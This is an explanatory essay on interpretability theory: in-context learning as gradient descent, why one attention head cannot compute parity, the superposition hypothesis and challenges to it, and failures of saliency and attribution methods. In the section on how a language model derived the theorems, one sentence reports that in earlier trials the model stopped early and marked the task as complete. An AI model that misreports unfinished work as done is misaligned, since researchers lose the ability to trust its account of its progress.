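In-context learning can mean that a model's predictions improve later in a text, but it often means more narrowly that the model performs a task after seeing examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, the prompt might list English words with their French translations, and the model then translates a new word. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model does this by running gradient descent within its own computation.

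They began with linear regression. The prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. Ordinary gradient descent would fit a matrix $W$ so that $Wx_i$ is close to $y_i$. Starting from $W_0$, one step on the squared error with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta W=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-W_0x_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

A single layer of *linear attention* can produce the same prediction as this step. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, without first converting them into positive numbers that sum to one. Each token contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues sets the weights as follows:

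- The matrices that compute the scores keep only the $x$ part of each token, so the score between the new input and example $i$ is $x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}$.
- The matrix that determines what the head copies turns example $i$ into its current error, $W_0x_i-y_i$.
- A final matrix multiplies everything by $\eta/N$.

The layer therefore adds

$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i-y_i)\,x_i^\top x_{\text{test}}=-\Delta W\,x_{\text{test}}$$

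to the $y$ part of the new token. If this part starts at $-W_0x_{\text{test}}$ and the output stage reverses the sign, the result is $(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$. This is exactly what the regression model would predict after one step, although the transformer's own weights have not changed.

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), the new input is 4, $W_0$ is zero and $\eta$ is 0.4. The scores are 4 and 8, so the prediction is $0.2\times(3\times4+6\times8)=12$. Both examples fit $y=3x$, so 12 is correct.

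von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear-attention layer on random regression problems with 10 examples and 10-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step at the best learning rate. After a simple rescaling, the trained matrices themselves matched the construction. Averaging the trained and constructed weights left the error unchanged, and both versions deteriorated in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. For this network, there is strong evidence that training found the constructed mechanism.

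The match was less direct in deeper networks. Transformers with two or five linear-attention layers did better than the same number of steps of ordinary gradient descent. To match them, von Oswald and colleagues used a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step. For the five-layer network, they had to tune 10 additional numbers, and averaging its weights with the constructed ones now increased the error. The agreement was also worse with ordinary attention.

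Language models receive an input and its answer as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues gave a two-layer network data in this form, it learned to join neighbouring tokens in the first layer, and its performance then matched that of one gradient descent step. The first layer does much the same job in an induction head. The researchers suspected that language models learn in context by similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only part of a complex process.

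### Possible, optimal and actual

"In-context learning is gradient descent" can mean that a transformer *can implement* gradient descent, that gradient descent is *optimal* for some idealized transformer, or that a trained language model *actually uses* it. The construction proves only that a transformer can implement it. Ahn and colleagues note in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) that implementing such algorithms requires specific weights, and that it was unclear whether training could find them.

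Proofs of optimality are more relevant to training, because training searches for weights with low error. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) cites a proof that one gradient step is optimal for a single layer of linear attention, but other methods can solve the regression problem better. If the prompt in the example above had contained (1, 3) twice, the same layer would predict $0.2\times(3\times4+3\times4)=4.8$, although the correct answer would still be 12.

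The best multiplier for the first prompt is $1/(1^2+2^2)=0.2$, and for the second it is $1/(1^2+1^2)=0.5$. A single linear-attention layer cannot do this division, so it has to use one multiplier for every prompt. If the two sets of inputs are equally common and the slope is as likely to be negative as positive, the multiplier with the smallest average squared error is

$$\frac{5+2}{5^2+2^2}\approx0.241 .$$

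The layer then predicts about 14.5 for the first prompt and 5.8 for the second, whereas ordinary least squares would get both right. Gradient descent is optimal here because the layer can compute so little else. A network with MLPs and many layers does not have this limitation.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued that the earlier results did not transfer to language models. The regression transformers had been trained on prompts made entirely of examples from the kind of task they would later be given. Language models are trained on ordinary text, and their ability to learn from examples emerges without that specialized training.

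Shen and colleagues also compared the constructed weights with those of the language model LLaMa-7B. For a model of that width, the construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that compute attention scores to be zero. LLaMa-7B's matrices contain far fewer near-zero entries.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that one can rotate the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. A rotation can turn a sparse matrix into a dense one:

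$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{becomes}\quad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

after a rotation by 45°. von Oswald and colleagues likewise stress that their construction is not unique. A fairer test would use a property that rotations preserve, such as the number of nonzero singular values.

A better argument is that the order of the examples affects the model's output. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on a batch, which adds up the errors from all the examples. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than those of models trained with common variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. This rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but the model might still approximate it while also being influenced by position.

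Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with actual training on the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, and tested the results on four language tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic. For each prompt, they listed the model's ten most probable next tokens. The lists from in-context learning and fine-tuning overlapped less than two lists from in-context learning with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples also reached only 42% accuracy on the news task. It took 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer.

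These experiments are evidence against the claim that giving a model examples is equivalent to fine-tuning it on them. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal, in which gradient descent updates a small implicit model that exists only in the activations. Shen and colleagues could not test every set of weights that might correspond to such a model, and they concluded that the equivalence remained an open hypothesis.

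Researchers disagreed even about how transformers trained on regression change as they get larger. According to Shen and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues found behaviour like gradient descent only in small models, while larger ones behaved more like least squares. Von Oswald and colleagues thought that larger models also used gradient descent, with added transformations of the data. Work on the idea continues, but *Softmax ≥ Linear* claims in its full title only that transformers "may" learn to classify in context by a form of gradient descent.

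### Why one head cannot compute parity

The claim that some computations need several heads began with an observation about modular addition. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) report in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* that, in a one-layer transformer trained on this task, a linear probe could recover parity (whether a number is odd or even) almost perfectly from the combined outputs of all the heads, but only weakly from the output of any single head. They give no figures, but the observation led them to ask whether a single head is incapable of the computation.

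The idealized model reads $n$ bits followed by a fixed query token. It has one attention layer and no MLP. A linear readout at the query token computes a weighted sum of the head outputs, with fixed weights, and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold.

Take one head and let $x_i$ be the $i$-th bit. Changing a bit from 0 to 1 adds the same vector to the embedding at any position, so it multiplies that position's unnormalised attention weight by a fixed factor $\alpha$ and adds a fixed amount $\beta$ to the value that the readout receives from it. The weight is therefore $\rho_i\alpha^{x_i}$ and the value is $m_i+\beta x_i$. Since $x_i$ is either 0 or 1,

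$$\alpha^{x_i}=1+(\alpha-1)x_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_i^2=x_i .$$

Both the weight and the product of weight and value are thus linear in $x_i$ (apart from a constant). The head's contribution is the sum of these products divided by the sum of the weights, which makes it a ratio of two linear functions, $N(x)/D(x)$, and $D(x)$ is always positive. If the readout adds a constant $c$, the answer is "yes" when

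$$c+\frac{N(x)}{D(x)}>0,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad c\,D(x)+N(x)>0 .$$

The left side of the second inequality is again linear, so one head can compute only *threshold functions*, which compare a weighted sum of the bits with a fixed number.

Parity is not a threshold function, even for two bits. Suppose $\theta_0+\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ were positive if and only if exactly one bit is 1. Then $\theta_0+\theta_1$ and $\theta_0+\theta_2$ would both be positive, so their sum, $2\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2$, would be positive. But $\theta_0$ and $\theta_0+\theta_1+\theta_2$ would both be zero or negative, and they have the same sum, which is a contradiction.

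With more heads, the total is a sum of such ratios. Multiplying it by all the denominators keeps its sign and gives a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of heads. Parity doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so averaging this polynomial over all orders gives a polynomial in the number of ones alone. Its sign must change each time the number of ones increases by one, from 0 to $n$, so it has at least $n$ roots. Its degree is therefore at least $n$, so there must be at least $n$ heads.

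Exactly $n$ heads are enough. For two bits with $z$ ones in total, the score

$$\frac{35}{z+2}-\frac{15}{z+1}-4$$

is −1.5 for no ones, about 0.17 for one and −0.25 for two. Each fraction is the contribution of one head. The same method shows that any function of the number of ones needs as many heads as there are changes in its answer as that number increases. Majority changes once and needs one head, while "exactly three ones" (out of more than three bits) changes twice and needs two.

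### How a language model derived the theorems

The language model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main results from a description of the problem and a single prompt. It worked for about nine and a half hours without human help or web access. The prompt included instructions to assume that a complete answer existed, keep several different approaches going, and spend at least eight hours before giving up. In earlier trials with less insistent instructions, the model had stopped early and marked the task as complete.

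The model wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. It formalized them in Lean only after the researchers asked, and the formalization took another 22 minutes. The researchers then selected the theorems, reorganized the code and checked that the Lean statements had the intended meaning.

In a separate search, the researchers asked the model for a function that needs more heads than the polynomial argument implies. It first found one with 128 bits and, after further requests, one with ten bits. A polynomial of degree 2 is enough for the ten-bit function, but two heads are not.

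Some of the results have independent support. Viswanathan and colleagues report that Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that parity needs exactly $n$ heads. Hsu and Xu obtained the same count for functions that depend only on the number of ones, using a model without positional information.

### From bits back to modular addition

The theorem does not apply directly to the network that prompted it, because that network reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, rather than a string of bits. But the argument for one head still works. Each number contributes separately to the numerator and the denominator, so the head's readout depends on whether $u(a)+v(b)$ is positive, for some functions $u$ and $v$.

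If parity here means whether $a+b$ is odd, the two-bit contradiction applies to any choice of one even and one odd value for each of $a$ and $b$. The readout must be wrong for at least one of the four resulting pairs, so a probe on one head can be right on at most about 75% of all pairs. It can reach that level by outputting "odd" whenever either number is odd, which is wrong only when both are.

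This explains why no single head could reveal parity perfectly, but not why the signal was weak. If the probe's accuracy was well below 75%, the rest of the shortfall came from what the network happened to learn. Two heads could in principle encode this parity exactly, but the theorem does not imply that the trained heads split the computation as the heads in the proof do.

The idealized model also has unlimited width and exact arithmetic, and it lacks an MLP, layer normalisation and further layers. The missing MLP matters most. Sanford and colleagues allowed any calculation after attention, and under that assumption one head is enough for parity. The head can attend equally to all the bits to get the proportion of ones, and the later calculation can convert this into odd or even. The $n$ heads are therefore needed when a linear readout must recover parity directly from the attention layer,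 but a complete transformer can compute parity with fewer.

Viswanathan and colleagues do not claim that the result transfers to large trained models. They suggest using the ratio formula to design probes that measure how many heads a feature requires. Such probes would help distinguish computations that the architecture forces a network to spread across heads from those that happened to spread during training. They have not yet built one.

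## Superposition, from toy network to working assumption

Many researchers applied a result about superposition in toy networks to large trained models, and it influenced which parts of a network they studied.

Superposition began as an explanation for why many neurons in image classifiers are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others proposed that such networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Nobody could check this directly because nobody had a list of the features a real network was supposed to represent.

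### A network whose features are known

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by inventing the features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network squeezes the list into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to recover it:

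$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$. Training minimises $\sum_i I_i(x_i-x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance assigned to the feature.

Without the ReLU, the network is linear, and the best such network provably represents each of the $m$ most important features in its own dimension and does not represent the rest. With the ReLU, trained networks did the same when features were usually active. As features became sparser, the networks began representing additional features in shared dimensions, starting with the least important.

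The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, shows why. Let each feature be active with probability $p=1-S$, and let the second be $I$ times as important as the first, with $I$ at most 1. The network can ignore the second feature and always output its average, at a cost of $I(p/3-p^2/4)$. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, with $W=(1,-1)$. If only one is active, the ReLU removes the negative output and the recovery is perfect. If both are active, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the average cost is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Superposition is therefore cheaper when

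$$p<\frac{4I}{2+5I}.$$

Two equally important features should share the dimension if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the threshold falls to 16%. The best weights switch abruptly at the threshold, and Elhage and colleagues call this switch a phase change. They compared the exact losses of a few natural configurations, then trained ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance. The calculations and the trained networks showed the same kind of abrupt change.

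### Five features in two dimensions

With five equally important features and two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others 144° apart. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, at full strength, the five outputs before the ReLU are

$$1,\quad 0.309,\quad -0.809,\quad -0.809,\quad 0.309 .$$

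The ReLU removes the two negative values, but the two neighbours still appear slightly active. A bias of −0.309 would remove this interference but would also lower the correct output to 0.691. Making the directions longer offsets that reduction, and with a squared length of 1.447 and a bias of −0.447, the outputs are exactly 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

That solution is perfect for features that are either on or off. Here features can take any value up to 1, and one at half strength comes out as 0.276 instead of 0.5. A smaller bias allows some interference but is better on average. The total squared error for inputs with exactly one active feature is as follows.

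| Squared length | Bias | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.064 |
| 1.447 | −0.447 | 0.032 |
| 1.4 | −0.3 | 0.016 |

All three are much better than representing two features perfectly and ignoring the other three, which gives a loss of 0.2. Elhage and colleagues report that the trained networks also used a slight negative bias, with longer directions to compensate.

The arrangement fails when features are active together. With the last row's weights, if two features 144° apart are both at full strength, their outputs are both zero, while the output for the inactive feature between them is 0.57. At 5% activity, only about one non-empty input in ten has more than one active feature, so such mistakes are tolerable. At 50% activity, four inputs in five have more than one.

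### What was proved and what training showed

The algebra shows which of several hand-picked configurations has the lowest loss. It does not cover every possible set of weights or show that training reaches the best configuration. In the pentagon case, training often failed to reach it, so the researchers had to fit each network several times and keep the result with the lowest loss.

Most of the paper's better-known results are observations. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues found this almost too elegant and thought it might partly be a quirk of the model. The arrangement also changed when features were no longer independent. Networks tended to represent features that occur together in perpendicular directions. When there was too little room, they placed such features side by side, and eventually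 merged them into one.

The hidden layer in these experiments has no nonlinear function, so it has no neurons in the usual sense, and rotating it changes nothing. The residual stream of a transformer is similar in this respect. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a second kind of network to output the absolute value of each feature. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features separately. When the features were sparse enough, networks with 40 neurons computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest activations would seem to represent only the main feature, and only their weaker activations would show the others.

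### Theorems about capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned the question into one about dividing a limited resource. They define the *capacity* given to feature $i$ as

$$C_i=\frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}.$$

A feature's capacity equals 1 when it is orthogonal to every other feature. In the pentagon, each feature has capacity $1/(1+2\times0.309^2+2\times0.809^2)=0.4$, so the five capacities sum to 2, the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues proved that this sum cannot exceed the number of dimensions. At the best allocation, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every partly represented feature. A feature that would still reduce the loss by more than this at capacity 1 gets a full dimension, and one that would reduce it by less even at capacity 0 gets none.

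They solved the allocation exactly for a network that squares its hidden values and has to output $\sum_i v_ix_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the answer depends on their kurtosis $k=\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. A feature shares dimensions only if

$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1}<v_i<\lambda,$$

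where $\lambda$ is set by the total capacity available. No value of $v_i$ satisfies this when $k$ is 3 or less, so superposition never occurs there. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and then uniform between a negative and an equal positive limit, has a kurtosis of $1.8/p$. Such features can share dimensions only if they are active less than 60% of the time.

This supports the toy network's main lesson, because features in a different network with a different task also get a full dimension, a shared one or none. The geometry differs, though. The squaring network's features form one large, loosely structured block instead of separate pentagons or pairs.

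### Theorems about computing

Storing features is easier than computing with them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that receives $m$ on/off features and must make the AND of every pair available to a linear readout. The obvious method uses one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it is active only when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both feature 3 and feature 7 gives an estimate of the AND of those features. If only 3 and 7 are on, all of these neurons output 1. If only 3 and 9 are on, the correct answer is 0, but any of these neurons that is also connected to feature 9 outputs 1. If one in twenty is, the average is 0.05. Hänni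 and colleagues proved that when at most a fixed number of features are on at once, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of $\log m$. When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the abstract gives a growth rate of about $m^{2/3}$ and the theorem in the main text gives about $\sqrt m$, both much slower than $m^2$.

These are statements about growth, as Hänni and colleagues acknowledge, and they can mislead at ordinary sizes. The proof of the first result uses a width proportional to $(\log m)^8/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With a proportionality constant of 1, natural logarithms and an error of 0.1, the construction needs about 520 million neurons for 1,000 features, while using one neuron per pair needs 499,500. On those assumptions, the construction needs fewer neurons only above around 390,000 features. Smaller networks may well do better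 than the proof guarantees, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

The readout also requires extra resources. *Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that it makes the network effectively two layers deep, and it needs a separate set of weights for every pair.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents all the ANDs in this sense, which they offer as a reason to expect the mechanism in real networks. But the result also means that finding a readout for an AND is poor evidence that the network learned it in training, much as interpretable features in randomised transformers are poor evidence of learned computation.

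*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) added the first lower bounds, for networks whose inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Superposition cannot compress an arbitrary collection of tasks indefinitely, because a network with $P$ parameters of $b$ bits each can compute at most $2^{bP}$ different functions.

### How much depends on the loss

The three main sets of results rest on rather different assumptions.

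| | Elhage and colleagues | Scherlis and colleagues | Hänni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | between 0 and 1 | mean 0, variance 1 | on or off |
| Sparsity | zero with probability $S$ | measured by kurtosis | at most $s$ on at once |
| Independence | assumed in most experiments | assumed | not needed |
| Importance | set for each feature | set for each feature | all equal |
| Aim | low average error, after a ReLU | low average error in one output | small error on every allowed input, with a linear readout |

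The last row matters most. When the pentagon's features are either on or off, and only one is on at a time, the network recovers them perfectly with the ReLU and the right bias. But the standard of Hänni and colleagues allows only a linear readout, which makes an error of at least 0.309 unavoidable for some input.

A looser standard has the opposite effect. If only one feature is active at a time and the loss counts only the error on that feature, any directions of length 1 give zero loss, because $W_i\cdot W_i\,x_i=x_i$. A linear network can then "represent" a hundred features in two dimensions, even though it never benefits from superposition under the original loss. It could even give all hundred the same direction, which would make it impossible to tell from the output which one was active. If other features are weakly active too, the directions have to spread out, but false signals on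 the features left out of the loss still don't increase it.

This loss may make the task unrealistically easy, since a later layer has to use the features with no indication of which ones are reliable. But the original loss isn't obviously right for a language model either, because training rewards the model for giving the correct token a high probability. A hundred directions spaced evenly around a circle can achieve that without a ReLU, because the correct direction always has the largest logit, and scaling up the logits brings its probability arbitrarily close to 1. How many features fit into a space therefore depends on what the rest of the network has to do with them.

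### From hypothesis to method

As far as Elhage and colleagues knew, nobody had unambiguously demonstrated feature superposition in a neural network before their 2022 paper. The paper showed that ordinary training can produce it, and suggested that real networks might be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. If so, researchers would need to undo this compression before they could interpret a network. The paper outlined three ways to do this: train models without superposition, find the overlapping directions after training, or combine the two.

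The second approach amounts to a standard problem called sparse coding, and sparse autoencoders became the usual tool for it. In 2023 Anthropic researchers used one to extract features from the MLP layer of a one-layer language model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace the field's move from neurons to learned dictionaries back to polysemanticity and the idea of superposition. By then the hypothesis had become a starting point for other work. In an abstract, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues refer to "ample evidence" that networks encode features in superposition, and say this makes it possible to extract interpretable representations.

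An autoencoder cannot by itself test the hypothesis. Its designer chooses a dictionary with more features than the activations have dimensions, so it will describe the activations that way whether or not the network represents more features than dimensions.

The toy paper's claims were more careful than much of what followed. Elhage and colleagues wrote in their summary of results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition itself, and the division into clean and polysemantic neurons, to generalise, but were much less sure about the geometry and the course of training. Their best evidence that the toy network was a good model was that its predictions matched earlier observations of polysemantic neurons.

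### Interference weights

If features overlap, so do the connections between them. The pentagon network's task is to copy each feature to its own output, but $W^\top W$ also contains connections of 0.309 and −0.809 between different features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections *interference weights*. They are present in the network but do nothing useful, and a researcher who reads a circuit from the weights may mistake them for part of the mechanism.

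The researchers trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared two that started from different random weights. The useful connections were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Connections between features and output tokens in the 2023 one-layer model had shown a similar pattern.

In this first toy network, the two kinds of weight differ in size, so discarding the small ones would solve the problem. In the language model, their sizes overlap. Olah and colleagues needed a more elaborate network to reproduce the overlap, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a specially structured set of true connections. They describe the right settings as tricky to find. The match shows that superposition could produce the observed pattern, but it is weaker evidence that superposition did produce it in the language model,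 because they searched for settings that would give this result.

A principled way to identify an interference weight is to remove it and see whether the loss gets worse. This isn't practical for a large model, because Anthropic trains replacement networks with tens of millions of features, and even ten million features per layer give $10^{14}$ possible connections between two layers. Olah and colleagues think interference weights may be the main obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one prompt. They present these ideas as a preliminary note and ask readers to give them low confidence.

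### The case against the original evidence

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Olah had first described it. Early interpretability researchers used InceptionV1 as their standard example.

The first published case of superposition was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He says he never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

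Cammarata's stronger evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons. He trained versions with architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, but kept the network's size and training data the same. In these versions, 99–100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. If the original network mixed its features because it had too few neurons, it is hard to see why the same number should now be enough.

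He also trained the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated features in each neuron. Instead, its neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has two *poles*, its positive and negative activations. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In the 2023 one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated study of another model that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

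Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each step followed from the last.

The essay describes itself as informal and as a working hypothesis. As Cammarata says, its percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. The second choice is critical because the toy network for absolute values produced clean strong activations and mixed weak ones, so an audit of strong activations cannot distinguish the two accounts.

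### Do the weak activations matter?

The essay's technical companion, by Tigges and colleagues, addresses this point in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected blocks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

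*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep if loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The paper also found that the model Goodfire tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the count includes an always-on block that the original test left alone.

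A long list of active neurons makes a circuit harder to follow, but it doesn't imply that any of those neurons is a mixture. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure but have not yet done so.

Other work supports the essay. Before it appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John". A neuron that stood for several unrelated features would tend to add all of them whenever it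 was active. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons made two unrelated additions at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

### Theorem, transfer or observation

Nothing in this dispute contradicts the theorems, which show that overlapping directions are optimal, or at least possible, if a network has more useful features than dimensions, the features are sparse enough and the loss has a certain form. The models assume, rather than derive, that a real network has more features than dimensions.

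The original observations were partly wrong. Cammarata thinks that the car circuit was a misreading and that weak tools made InceptionV1's late layers look less coherent than they were. But the polysemantic neurons existed, and people had good reason to look for an explanation.

The inference from toy to real networks was weaker than either. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons in toy networks, but it may not be what produces them in real networks, since architectural faults and recursive generalization would also explain them. The toy model's main support was its agreement with the observation of these neurons in real networks, so a rival explanation removes much of that support without showing that the model is wrong.

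How much it removes depends on the part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She does not expect it in MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. The toy model's assumptions also fit the residual stream best. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, so the token directions cannot all be perpendicular, and exactly one token is active at each position at the embedding. If Linsefors is right, the case for sparse autoencoders is much stronger for the residual stream than for MLP neurons, where Anthropic first used them.

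The toy model assumes that features add up and that a stronger feature means a longer vector in the same direction. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. He also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task. He optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they may not be ones that the model normally uses, although he sees no reason to call the directions from autoencoders more natural. Some directions may still behave linearly, but researchers would have to check this for each feature they want to interpret.

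## Theorems about what interpretation methods cannot show

The theorems in the last two sections are about networks, but others, such as Kadu and colleagues' proof about activation patching, are about the methods researchers use to study networks. Most of these proofs describe two networks, or two explanations of one network, that differ on the point in question but give the same result under the method, so nobody can settle the point from that result alone.

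### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's answer. The simplest is the gradient, which measures how much a class's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers devised variants that look cleaner. *Guided backpropagation*, for example, works backwards through the network like the gradient, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.

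In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture even when the whole network was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. For *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, the signs of the values soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the test image remained visible.

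A theorem about guided backpropagation had appeared five months earlier. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, considered a network with one layer of random filters. At an image patch $y$, the map is a sum of the filters $w_i$ that are active there, each multiplied by its weight $V_i$ in the class score:

$$\sum_{i\,:\,w_i\cdot y>0} V_i\,w_i .$$

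Every active filter points partly along the image patch $y$ and partly in random other directions. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive $V_i$, so with many filters the parts along $y$ add up, the random parts average out, and the sum points along $y$. The map therefore approximates the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about. On the order of a thousand small colour filters are enough for a close match. In the ordinary gradient the $V_i$ have both signs, so the parts along $y$ cancel too and only noise remains.

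The proof assumes random weights, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply directly to trained ones. For a trained network, they relied on experiments, in which the maps for different classes were almost identical.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several other popular methods also failed the randomisation test, and proved why for those that pass back only positive contributions. These methods multiply one non-negative matrix per layer. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and every layer has the matrix

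$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.4\\0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The explanation for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the one for "dog" as (0, 1). After one layer they are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). After ten layers both are about (0.667, 0.333), differing by only 0.0001. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, any long product of non-negative matrices behaves like this. The last layers, which decide between cat and dog, then have almost no influence on the map. In a trained image classifier, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture differed by a total of 0.0004. The one method of this family that passed the test, DeepLIFT, lets positive and negative contributions mix. It failed when the researchers removed the mixing, as the theory implied it would.

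### An impossibility theorem for attribution

Researchers often preferred integrated gradients and a related method, SHAP, because both provably satisfy two axioms. *Completeness* requires the features' scores to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. *Linearity* requires that, if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that satisfying these axioms is a disadvantage for some common purposes.

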